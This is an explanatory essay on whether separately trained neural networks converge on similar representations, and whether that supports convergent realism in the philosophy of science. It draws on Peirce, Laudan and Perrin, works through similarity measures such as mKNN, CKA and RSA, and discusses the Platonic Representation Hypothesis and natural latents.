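# Representational Convergence Across Neural Networks as Evidence for Convergent Realism

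## Background: convergent realism, and how two networks are compared

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrange their inputs in similar ways. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training uses examples to adjust the weights until the program does a task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. The network turns each input into a list of numbers on the way to its answer, and a researcher can compare these lists to work out which inputs the network treats as alike. Two networks can differ in design, training data and even modality (the kind of data they take in, such as photographs or text) and still partly match in which things they treat as alike.

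Convergent realism is the view in the philosophy of science that successive successful theories come closer to the truth about a world that does not depend on us. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and names convergent realism as a related idea. Whether agreement among networks is evidence for convergent realism depends partly on an argument that philosophers have disputed for decades, and partly on how we measure agreement.

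### What convergent realists hold

Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, an essay of 1878, imagined several people measuring the speed of light. One works from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, others with the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault, still others by comparing electrical measurements. Their results differ at first. As each investigator improves his method, the results "move steadily together toward a destined centre". Peirce thought that all research goes this way, and he defined truth accordingly, as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". The real is whatever that opinion represents. (By fate he meant only what is sure to happen.)

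For him, the only agreement that counts is the one that further inquiry would produce and could not overturn. He allowed that a whole species might settle on an arbitrary proposition and hold it until the species died out. The proposition would still not be true, because another species with the ability and the will to investigate would reach a different conclusion.

For Peirce, then, convergence is part of what the word "true" means. The realists of the 1970s instead took truth to be independent of convergence and used it to explain why science converges. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* includes among their commitments a determinate world that is independent of mind and language. On the realists' reading, present agreement is therefore evidence of a truth that does not depend on it, while for Peirce it is at most a forecast of final agreement.

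The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) presented realism as an empirical hypothesis, using two principles from Richard Boyd: the terms of a mature science typically refer to things in the world, and its laws are typically approximately true. As part of his evidence, he noted that scientists replacing a theory try to keep its mechanisms or show that they are limiting cases of the new ones, in the way that Newton's mechanics gives nearly the same answers as Einstein's at speeds far below that of light. This is often the hardest way to build a theory that fits both the old data and the new, yet Putnam observed that it has led to successes from the discovery of Neptune to that of the positron. A realist can explain these successes by saying that the old theory was partly right about the world. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam uses "converge" to mean that earlier theories are very often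 limiting cases of later ones. He also wrote there that speakers mirror the world by constructing a symbolic representation of their environment, and much the same claim could be made about neural networks.

Larry Laudan, a philosopher who thought that all this was mistaken, did realism the service of writing it down. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, attributed five theses to the position, with the warning that probably no single realist accepts them all:

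1. Theories in the mature sciences are typically approximately true, and newer theories are closer to the truth than older ones in the same field.
2. The terms of these theories, including the terms for unobservable things, refer to things that exist.
3. Successive theories preserve the relations and the apparent referents of their predecessors, so that the older theories become limiting cases.
4. A new theory does explain, and should explain, why its predecessor succeeded as far as it did.
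5. The first four theses entail that science should succeed, and they are the best explanation, if not the only one, of the fact that it does. The success of science therefore confirms them.

His historical objection is that many past theories were successful and well confirmed even though, according to current science, their central terms referred to nothing real. Examples include phlogiston, caloric, and the optical ether. The ether theory even correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. If successful theories were so often this deeply wrong, the success of present theories does not justify believing in the things they postulate.

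Laudan also objected that nobody had defined "approximately true" well enough to show that an approximately true theory would have to be successful. For example, if a theory counts as approximately true when it has far more true consequences than false ones, every consequence that anyone has tested so far might still be false.

Hardin and Rosenberg's *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) offered the realist two replies to the historical objection. The first is that a theory may be approximately true even though its central terms fail to refer. For example, nothing in the world matches the gene as Mendel conceived it, but his laws about how traits pass to offspring are close to the truth. Alternatively, the realist can let a term refer to whatever plays the causal role that the old theory assigned to it, so that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field.

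Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, found the causal-role account of reference far too permissive. Aristotle explained the fall of heavy bodies by their natural place, Descartes by vortices and Newton by gravitational attraction. Hardly anyone would say that all three referred to the same thing just because they were working on the same problem. Laudan also objected that Hardin and Rosenberg use present biology to judge Mendel. If a theory can succeed while being wrong about its entities, the success of present biology gives us no grounds to trust its account of genes.

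This objection seems right against the five theses taken together, but it is weaker against someone who claims only that Mendel's ratios were correct. Structural realists make roughly that claim in general. They hold that science gets the relations among things right, but not their nature. Their position has an obvious appeal for networks, because researchers who compare two networks are also comparing relations. Other realists try to identify the parts of a false theory that produced its success, and argue that those parts were approximately true. Vickers (2013) describes this as one of the most prominent replies to Laudan. In hindsight, it is easy to declare that whatever survived was responsible for the success, so Vickers considers a recipe for identifying the responsible parts in advance. Stanford (2003) had already judged that the leading defences, including Hardin and Rosenberg's,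 win only Pyrrhic victories.

### Independent routes to one answer

Much of that debate concerns theories that succeed one another over time. The network evidence looks more like another case that realists like to cite, in which different methods arrived at the same answer in parallel.

Around 1900, scientists still disputed whether atoms and molecules existed. If they do, a standard quantity of any substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen, contains a definite number of molecules, called Avogadro's number (N). Physicists had estimated N from the viscosity of gases, but their results ranged from 40 to 120 × 10²². In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, the French physicist Jean Perrin (1926) said that such estimates could not convince anyone by themselves because they rested on uncertain hypotheses, but that people would be convinced if "entirely different paths" led to the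 same values.

One of Perrin's own methods for finding Avogadro's number, N, treated a suspension of tiny resin grains in water as a miniature atmosphere. Air thins out with height, and gases with heavier molecules thin out faster. The density of oxygen at 0 °C halves every 5 kilometres. If the resin grains obey the same law and their concentration halves over a height a billion times smaller, then each grain, after a correction for buoyancy, must weigh a billion times as much as an oxygen molecule. A grain is large enough for an experimenter to determine its weight, which gives the weight of the molecule and then N. Perrin used grains whose masses differed fifty-fold, changed the resin and the liquid, and varied the temperature from −9 to 60 °C. N stayed the same within experimental error, and his most careful measurement gave 68 × 10²².

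Denser suspensions gave Perrin 62 and 60 on the same scale. The jittering of single grains gave 64, and their rotation gave 65. Other people got 65 from the blueness of the sky, 64 from the radiation of hot bodies, 61 from the electric charge on specks of dust, and between 62 and 70 from counting the helium atoms emitted by radioactive substances. The cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point gave 75, the worst fit. The modern value is 60.2, somewhat below 64, Perrin's crude average of his own five results. The agreement therefore persuaded people that molecules existed before anyone had quite the right number.

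Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, gives the usual explanation of why agreement of this kind is persuasive by comparing it to the testimony of witnesses. If several people who have not conferred, been coached or been bribed tell the same story, the event very probably took place, because stories they invented independently would be unlikely to match. Suppose each route to a result has a chance p of landing in a given narrow band if there is nothing to find. The chance that all n routes land in the same band as the first is then p^(n−1). For the thirteen determinations that Perrin assembled, with p at one in ten, that chance is one in a trillion.

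But the multiplication is valid only if the routes are independent. If all thirteen had relied on one faulty instrument, they would have agreed whether or not molecules exist. Agreement is therefore strong evidence against luck, but much weaker evidence for a shared truth over a shared error, since either would produce it.

Coko therefore thinks the bare argument from coincidence understates the case. He finds the agreement persuasive because it was numerical and close, the procedures rested on different theories and had different origins, some of them were highly reliable, there were many of them, and no discordant results remained in the end. When discrepancies appeared, researchers could explain them. For example, Perrin at one point obtained 69 from the jittering grains. His collaborator René Costantin then found that a nearby wall slows the motion, and away from the walls the figure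 fell to 64.

Philosophers still disagree about what the agreement established. In Coko's summary, Wesley Salmon took it as an argument for a common cause. Nancy Cartwright, quoted in Mayo (1986), thought it supported an inference to "the most probable cause", and added that the molecule inferred this way is not the molecule of any particular theory. Her conclusion is usefully limited to the claim that something exists and comes in countable units.

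Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, resists even this step. He starts from two demands that the mathematician Hermann Weyl made on any theory. Each significant quantity must be measurable, with the help of the theory itself where necessary, and different measurements of it must give the same value. For example, an Atwood machine, two weights hung over a pulley, measures mass only if one already assumes Newton's laws, which van Fraassen finds acceptable. He reads Perrin's work as meeting these demands for the kinetic theory, and on this reading the reality of atoms is not at issue. The view is attractive because thirteen equations that share a single unknown reduce to twelve that contain only observable quantities. A cautious person could stop there, but a realist will want to know why those twelve hold.

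Van Fraassen takes a further condition from Clark Glymour, and it applies to networks whatever one thinks about atoms. Because the theory helps to produce the measurement, agreement counts as evidence only if some possible outcome would have refuted the hypothesis. The corresponding worry for networks is that a similarity score might be high for almost any pair.

### Three claims that come apart

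Someone who says that networks are converging on reality is claiming at least that networks agree with one another, that they agree because of how the world is, and that humans track the same structure. The third claim is easy to assume without stating it.

The claims can fail separately. If cows nearly always stand on grass in a large collection of photographs, two networks trained on it might both place cows close to meadows. Their agreement would be real, but photographers' habits would largely explain it. Two networks might also pick up a real regularity in medical scans that no radiologist has noticed. The world would then explain their agreement, but humans would not share it. Humans and a language model can also agree because the model learned from human writing, in which case their agreement largely reflects the source of the text and provides little evidence about a world independent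 of us.

Putnam and Laudan argued about whether later theories preserve earlier ones, whereas the network studies mostly compare systems trained side by side. By Putnam's own account, scientists try hard to preserve the old theory, so its survival may be partly due to their efforts. The network evidence is better in this respect, because a network that starts from random weights has no predecessor to preserve. However, two networks may have learned from overlapping data with much the same design, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than that of Perrin's routes, which passed through different branches of physics. Peirce's astronomers are perhaps the closest parallel, since they work side by side and their results converge as their methods improve.

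A theory also consists of claims that can be true or false, whereas a list of numbers inside a network contains no claims. Calling the numbers accurate requires an account of which structure in the world they ought to match, so Laudan's complaint about approximate truth applies here in a new form. Researchers can compute how close two networks are to each other, but not how close either is to the world until someone has specified what to compare it with.

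### Representations and kernels

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) from the previous layer, combines the numbers using its weights, and passes on a new vector. The vector a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Mathematically, a representation is a function f that assigns a vector f(x) to each input x. Each layer has its own representation, so anyone comparing two networks has to specify which layers they are using.

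Comparing two such lists entry by entry would be pointless. The seventeenth number in one network has no particular connection with the seventeenth number in another, and the lists may not even have the same length. Researchers therefore compare what each network does with pairs of inputs. As Huh and colleagues define it, the kernel of a representation is the table that holds, for every pair of inputs, the inner product of their two vectors:

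K(x, y) = f(x) · f(y)

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If dog is (2, 1) and wolf is (2, 0), their inner product is 4. Swapping the two entries in every vector still gives 4, because the inner product does not depend on the arbitrary order of the entries. For the same hundred inputs, the inner products of every pair form a table of a hundred rows by a hundred columns, whatever the length of a network's vectors, so the tables from two networks can be compared directly.

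The two networks can take different kinds of input, as long as the inputs come in pairs. To compare a vision network with a language network, Huh and colleagues took images from Wikipedia with their captions, filled one table from the images and the other from the captions, and measured how similar the tables were. They call this similarity "alignment", but "representational similarity" is safer because "alignment" has another meaning in AI safety.

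### Three ways to score the similarity

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, is the measure on which Huh and colleagues mainly rely. Choose a number k. For each input i, let A(i) be the set of the k inputs that network A places nearest to it, and B(i) the corresponding set for network B. With n inputs in all,

mKNN(A, B) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

The vertical bars denote the number of inputs the two sets share. A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both networks. The average score expected by chance is about k/(n − 1), which is tiny for thousands of inputs but substantial for four. "Nearest" can mean having the largest inner product or the smallest distance, and these definitions give the same neighbours when all the vectors have equal length.

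mKNN depends only on which items are in each neighbour set, not on their order. If neighbours are chosen by distance, shifting, rotating, reflecting or evenly enlarging the whole arrangement doesn't change the score. Neither does moving remote items further away by any amount. But even a tiny movement lowers the score if it swaps one neighbour for another.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Huh and colleagues credit to Kornblith and colleagues, takes the entire table into account. First centre each representation, by subtracting from every entry of the vectors that entry's average over all inputs. Then compute the two kernels, K for network A and L for network B. In its linear version the score is

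CKA(A, B) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

with the sums running over all pairs of inputs. The numerator is large when the same pairs have large entries in both tables, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Shifts, rotations, reflections and even enlargement leave linear CKA unchanged. Pushing one item far away does not. Because the formula multiplies entries together, the largest ones count for most, and a few extreme inputs can settle the score.

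Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, works from distances. List the distance between every pair of inputs in network A, make the same list for network B, and correlate the two:

RSA(A, B) = corr( dA(i, j), dB(i, j) ), over all pairs with i < j

Shifting, rotating or reflecting an arrangement does not change any distance, so the RSA score stays the same. If RSA uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, multiplying every distance in one network by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves the score unchanged. With a rank correlation, the score stays the same under any change that keeps the distances in the same order.

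Stretching vectors unevenly can change all three scores. For example, multiplying the same entry of every vector by a hundred loses no information, since the step is reversible, but it may change the distances, inner products and neighbours.

### Four items on a line

A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Three networks each represent dog, wolf, cat and car by a single number. Network A places them at 0, 1, 3 and 10, network B at 0, 2, 3 and 10, and network C at 0, 1, 3 and 100. The wolf is closer to the dog in A but closer to the cat in B. Network C differs from A only in placing the car much farther from the animals.

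With k = 1 and neighbours chosen by distance, the dog's nearest neighbour in A is the wolf, the wolf's is the dog, the cat's is the wolf and the car's is the cat. In B, only the wolf's nearest neighbour is different: it is the cat. A and B therefore agree on three of the four items, and their mKNN is 0.75. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in C as in A, so the mKNN between A and C is 1.

To compute CKA, we first centre the positions. A becomes −3.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 6.5, and B becomes −3.75, −1.75, −0.75 and 6.25. When a representation is a single number, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. The products of A and B sum to 58.5, and the squares of A and B sum to 61 and 56.75 respectively, so the score is 58.5² / (61 × 56.75), or about 0.99. For A and C, the same steps give 646² / (61 × 7306), or about 0.94.

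| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| mKNN, k = 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| RSA, ordinary correlation | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| RSA, rank correlation | 0.94 | 1 |

By CKA, B is the network most similar to A, but by mKNN it is C. RSA can give either result, depending on the type of correlation. None of these results is wrong, and which one matters depends on what you care about. C groups the same animals together as A but changes the overall layout, while B keeps the layout but changes the grouping.

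The far-off car can also keep linear CKA high when the animals are arranged differently. Reversing the animals in network C puts the cat at 0, the wolf at 1 and the dog at 3. Linear CKA between the original and the reversed version is still 0.998, because the gap between the car and everything else is much larger than the other gaps. mKNN falls to 0.5.

### Stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use what another has computed. Researchers join the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another through a simple map, and train only that map. Each output of the map is usually a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If the hybrid performs the task well, the late layers can use the other network's representation once the map has transformed it. Such a map can undo an uneven stretch, so two networks may stitch together well even if their kernels look quite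 different. The map has to stay simple because a powerful enough one could learn to do the missing computation itself.

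## The view that networks are converging on a model of reality

In a 2024 position paper, MIT researchers Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to explain why networks with different designs, objectives and data seem to be growing more alike. They argue that the networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They picture a single world (Z). A camera turns part of it into images (X), and a writer turns part of it into text (Y). A network receives only the images or only the text, but both come from Z, so two networks that learn their own data well enough should represent the same things as similar.

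A statistical model, in this view, is the joint probability distribution over the events that produce the data, which is roughly a description of what happens, how often, and together with what else. A scientific theory usually offers more than this. A perfect record of which symptoms occur together would be a statistical model even if it included nothing about the disease that causes them.

The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only through shadows on a wall. But Gyges reports in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that one of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis did not mean to "advocate wholesale, unelaborated Platonism". The comparison with convergent realism is a better guide to what they intended. On their project page, Huh and colleagues describe scientists as converging on truth through observation and add that "our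 position is that deep nets work similarly".

Huh and colleagues also distinguish two claims. Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak had earlier described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way, like the happy families in Tolstoy's first sentence. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects the world behind the data. The experiments mostly concern agreement among networks, and Huh and colleagues rely on a theoretical argument to connect that agreement to the world.

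### Seventy-eight vision models

Their first experiment compared 78 vision models. They measured competence on 19 image-classification tasks from varied domains, training a linear classifier on each network's representation without changing the network itself. They counted a task as solved if the network reached at least 80 per cent of the best score that any of the 78 achieved on it. They then grouped the networks by how many tasks they solved and calculated the average mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs of places.

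Networks that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues summarize this by adapting Tolstoy: "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". On a map that places similar networks close together, the stronger ones formed a tight cluster and the others were scattered.

Of the 78 networks, 17 were vision transformers, a newer design, ranging from tiny to giant. The other 61 were ResNets, an older design. One ResNet was untrained, with random weights, and 56 of the other 60 had learned from special datasets that included many synthetic images. A network trained on artificial patterns will probably do badly on photographs and represent them in unusual ways. The strong networks may therefore resemble one another partly because they learned from ordinary photographs, while the weak ones learned from dozens of different sources. Competence and similarity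 are correlated among these networks, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the similarity is due to competence.

### Pictures and captions

Even a perfect result of this kind would leave doubt about whether networks are converging on a model of reality, because stronger networks trained on the same data may grow more alike by getting better at picking up the quirks of that data. As Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains, convergence between networks with different training sets would be better evidence that they are picking up features of the world, and convergence between modalities would be better still. Quirks of photographs, for example, have no obvious reason to appear in text.

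Huh's team therefore compared five vision models with 11 language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and mKNN with ten neighbours. Because nobody knows which layers should correspond, they compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They represented each caption by averaging over all its words, because the vector for the last word alone showed no strong similarity to the images.

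They ranked the language models by how well each predicted four million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Better language models were more similar to the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, was more similar to the language models than the purely visual models were, as one would expect. This similarity fell after CLIP was trained further on image classification.

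The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, which means that a vision model and a language model shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance score at about 0.01 and finds that the score falls when the neighbours are drawn from far more images. The original result is therefore well above chance but very far from identity, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. They leave open whether the missing 0.84 is noise or a real difference. Selecting the best pair of layers also raises the score somewhat, and later researchers have tried to correct for this.

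The team first used centered kernel alignment (CKA) and found only a very weak trend, even between networks of the same modality. They considered CKA too strict, because it may not matter whether two networks agree on how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, so they switched to comparing nearest neighbours. That is reasonable for such unrelated items, but when they built a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours and varied how many it included, the trend became clearer as the number shrank. From the beginning, then, the evidence for convergence between modalities was about which items are near each other, and much less about the overall layout of the representations.

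Huh and colleagues also looked for a link between similarity and performance. If the networks are approaching an accurate picture of the world, those closer to it should be more capable. Language models more similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels, scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The hypothesis predicts this result, but so does the more modest idea that larger models trained on more data improve at everything and also become more similar to vision models.

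### Why networks might converge

Training a network amounts to searching a set F of possible functions for the one with the lowest total cost:

f* = the f in F that minimises [average of L(f, x) over the dataset] + R(f)

L measures how badly f does on an example x, and R is an optional penalty on complexity. Huh and colleagues find a pressure towards convergence in each part of this formula.

The pressure from many tasks comes from the data and the loss L. A network that only has to tell day from night could use average brightness, the colour of the sky or the presence of lit windows. Far fewer representations would work if it also had to name animals, judge distances and read road signs. Every further task or example rules out some representations, leaving fewer that work for general-purpose networks. Huh and colleagues count next-word prediction as many tasks at once, since predicting all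 kinds of text takes all kinds of knowledge.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had made the same point about models of the brain. Their contravariance principle is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. This must be true in the sense that if everything that solves task A also solves task B, then A has no more solutions than B. But the solutions can be few without being similar. The equation x² = 4 has only two solutions, and they are on opposite sides of zero. Inferring similarity requires some further reason to think that the solutions are close together, which the principle does not provide.

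Greater capacity pushes networks toward convergence by enlarging F, the set of functions a network can express. Suppose one representation is the best possible for the usual training objectives. Small networks may be unable to express it, so each learns whatever representation it can. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, so they should converge on it even if their designs differ. This argument works only if there is a single best representation, or a group of very similar ones, and if different training objectives share it. Huh and colleagues state both conditions as suppositions.

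A network with a billion weights also has many more ways to produce the same answers than a small one, and some of them are needlessly complicated. A preference for simplicity is supposed to solve this problem. Developers often add a penalty that discourages large weights, and even without one, training tends to produce simple functions that fit the data. If this tendency grows with size, as Huh and colleagues suggest, larger networks should converge on the same simple solution.

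It is less clear why the simple solution should be the true one. Huh and colleagues appeal to the idea that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. Yet simple laws produce complicated scenes, such as kitchens and streets, and what counts as simple for a network depends on its design. Two networks with the same preference for simplicity may well arrive at the same oversimplification. Like measurements made with the same instrument, their results would not be independent in the way Perrin's were.

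The argument from data has a similar gap. As a dataset grows, a network that does well on it also does better on fresh examples from the same source. Huh and colleagues call that source "reality", but for a language model it is the text that people have written and kept. The difference between the source and reality might be small for the dataset they imagine, which contains the whole internet and every scientific measurement, but their own prediction about bias shows that it can be large. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, and so to reflect those biases more accurately. A network that reproduces a prejudice at exactly its original strength has converged on the data, but that does not make it right about people.

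### A proof for an idealised world

The most precise part of the case is a proof that certain networks would converge in a simplified world. Huh and colleagues offer the representation those networks would converge on as one candidate for a "model of reality".

Their world is a sequence of separate events, z₁, z₂, …. Nobody has direct access to an event. Each modality has an observation function that turns every event into exactly one observation, such as a patch of colour or a word, and no two events produce the same observation. Such a function is called a bijection, and anyone who knew it could recover the event from the observation.

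Next, consider which events occur close together in time. Choose a window, draw pairs of events that fall within it, and let P(a, b) be the probability that the pair consists of a and b. Let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities of each event separately. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often the two really occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) ]

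Suppose red and orange each have probability 0.2, and the pair has probability 0.1. If the two were independent, the pair would have probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The ratio is 0.1 / 0.04 = 2.5, so the PMI is log 2.5, or about 0.92 with natural logarithms. A PMI of zero would mean that the two occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI would mean that they do so less often.

A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell real pairs from fake ones. A real pair consists of two observations from the same window, while a fake pair consists of two that someone drew independently. If real and fake pairs are equally common, then a red and orange pair is 2.5 times as likely to be real as fake, and the best possible guess is that it is real with probability 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. In general, if a fraction p of all pairs are real, Bayes' rule gives

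log ( odds that the pair is real ) = PMI(a, b) + log ( p / (1 − p) )

The last term is the same for every pair. Now require the learner to compute its answer as the inner product of its two vectors, f(a) · f(b). The training loss is lowest when this inner product equals the log odds, so the best learner has

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

for some constant c. The left side is the kernel. A second common form of contrastive training, in which the learner picks the real partner out of several candidates, leads to the same place. There the added term could at first depend on a, but swapping a and b changes neither the inner product nor the PMI, so it has to be a constant as well.

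The last step brings in the modalities. Because each observation stands for exactly one event, the word "red" and the red patch have the same probability as the red event, and the same holds for every pair. The PMI values are therefore identical in images, in text and among the events themselves. Writing f_X for the image learner and f_Y for the text learner,

f_X(x_a) · f_X(x_b) − c_X = PMI(z_a, z_b) = f_Y(y_a) · f_Y(y_b) − c_Y

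Two learners with no data in common end up with the same kernel, apart from a constant. Their vectors may still differ by a rotation, which does not change the kernel.

This works only if vectors with the required inner products exist. Not every table of numbers is a table of inner products, since, for example, no vector has a negative inner product with itself. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if each event recurs near itself often enough. As stated, the condition also requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance, which would exclude the red and orange above. They call the condition somewhat strict and expect it can be relaxed, which seems right, since an approximate match would be enough for their purpose.

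The argument depends far more on the assumption that observations lose no information. Suppose the example also includes pink, which has probability 0.2 and occurs with red with probability 0.02. Its PMI with red is log (0.02 / 0.04) = log 0.5, or about −0.69. Images distinguish orange from pink, but suppose a language has a single word for both. That word has probability 0.4 and occurs with "red" with probability 0.12, so its PMI with "red" is log (0.12 / 0.08) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. The image kernel has a positive value for orange with red and a negative value for pink with red, while the text kernel has a single, mildly positive value. Further training on text can't recover the two separate values.

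The learners must also draw on the same events and use the same window. If photographers mostly record sunsets and writers mostly record quarrels, the two sets of probabilities differ, and so do the kernels. The language models in the Wikipedia experiment predict the next word instead of sorting pairs, so the proof does not strictly cover them, although Huh and colleagues cite other work in which predictive training also picks up which things occur together. Later theorems deal with other kinds of training.

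The proof assumes surprisingly little about reality for an argument used to support realism. Huh and colleagues remark that an "event" can be a state of the world at a moment or just a label for grouping observations, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. The proof shows that learners will agree if their data have the same co-occurrence statistics. It does not show that these statistics belong to a world independent of us, so an antirealist such as van Fraassen could accept all of it.

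### Colours in pictures and in words

Huh and colleagues then tested the idea on colours in real images. They sorted the colours in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into bins and treated each bin only as a label, so that the numbers an image file uses for red and orange could not make the two look similar. They counted how often each pair of colours occurred together in pixels no more than four pixels apart. They calculated PMI from these counts, took a high PMI to mean a short distance, and looked for the three-dimensional arrangement of colours that best fitted those distances.

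For language they used 20 English colour words. They put each word into three plain sentences, such as one saying that a thing's colour is red, and took vectors from two language models, one trained to fill in missing words and the other a contrastive learner built on the same design. The distances between these vectors gave two more arrangements of the colours. They compared the arrangements with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that colours an equal distance apart look roughly equally different to a human viewer. After rotating, shifting, scaling and if necessary flipping the arrangements to match CIELAB, they found roughly the same layout in all of them.

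The agreement is judged by eye from plots placed side by side, and it covers a small and orderly domain. The pixel result is still interesting because it involved no words. Neighbouring pixels often belong to one surface under slowly changing light, so similar colours turn up together, and counting how often they do recovers an arrangement of colours close to the one people perceive. We can therefore at least identify a fact about the world that might explain the result. The data are not wholly independent of us, though, since cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. The language result is weaker evidence about the world, since the people who wrote the text could see. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues had already found in 2021 that language models' distances between colours match human perception, and that the match improves with model size.

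### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, reached a related view from a different direction. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that "many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions" (Erik, Leon and Lawrence, *Natural Abstractions*). In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he discusses "information at a distance". The positions of all the molecules in a room affect what happens inside it, but little except the temperature makes a difference to someone elsewhere in the building. If only a small summary of a thing matters from far away, different minds have reason to pick the same summary.

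Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into mathematics. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

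Their standard example is a gas in equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated portions. Both portions have the same temperature, so we could work it out from either one. Once we know the temperature, we can infer practically nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one portion from those in the other. Temperature is therefore at least approximately a natural latent.

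Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. This is because Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes Alice's latent, since it can be read off either part.

Conversely, only natural latents give Alice the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂. For the guarantee to cover this case, Alice's latent must be computable from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be computable from X₂ alone as well.

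The result also tolerates small errors. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The median of each batch shows whether heads or tails came up more often, and the two medians usually match unless the coin is nearly fair. Knowing the second batch's median leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the first's. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

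Wentworth and Lorell apply this to the history of science and come close to Laudan's third thesis, that new theories preserve what their predecessors got right. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and described them with a natural latent, then a new theory that explains how those parts are related must contain the old concept in some form. This version of convergent realism therefore predicts which concepts should survive. In Laudan's example of caloric, physicists gave up the fluid but kept temperature, as we would expect if temperature was a natural latent and the fluid was an unnecessary addition.

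The theorem gives only limited support for convergence among networks, because it assumes that both agents already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two parts. Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem does not show that training will find them when they do. Wentworth and Lorell suggest only that systems with limited room for information should often find them. Their evidence that networks share concepts includes the experiments of Huh and colleagues, so the two views do not support convergence independently.

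### Lost information and other limits

The most serious objection Huh and colleagues raise to their own hypothesis is that real observations lose information. For example, a verbal description can't convey the sight of a total eclipse, the word "apple" leaves open whether the fruit is red or green, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore suggest a weaker version, in which two representations can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and the capacity of each network.

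This version predicts that language models' representations will be more similar to vision models' when captions describe images in more detail. In a test of this, a language model shortened long, detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and the longer captions did produce more similar representations. Captions that leave things out may therefore explain part of the gap between the similarity score and 1. They probably don't explain all of it, because Koepke and colleagues found that the gains level off somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

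Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), two of whom were among the original four, suspected that the earlier experiment had underestimated the similarity because it took a language model's vectors while the model was only reading the caption. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, they had models trained only on text continue each caption for 128 tokens, and averaged the vectors over the continuation. This alone made the models' representations more similar to a vision model's. Instructing the models to imagine seeing the scene increased the similarity further, and instructing them to imagine hearing it made their representations more similar to an audio model's.

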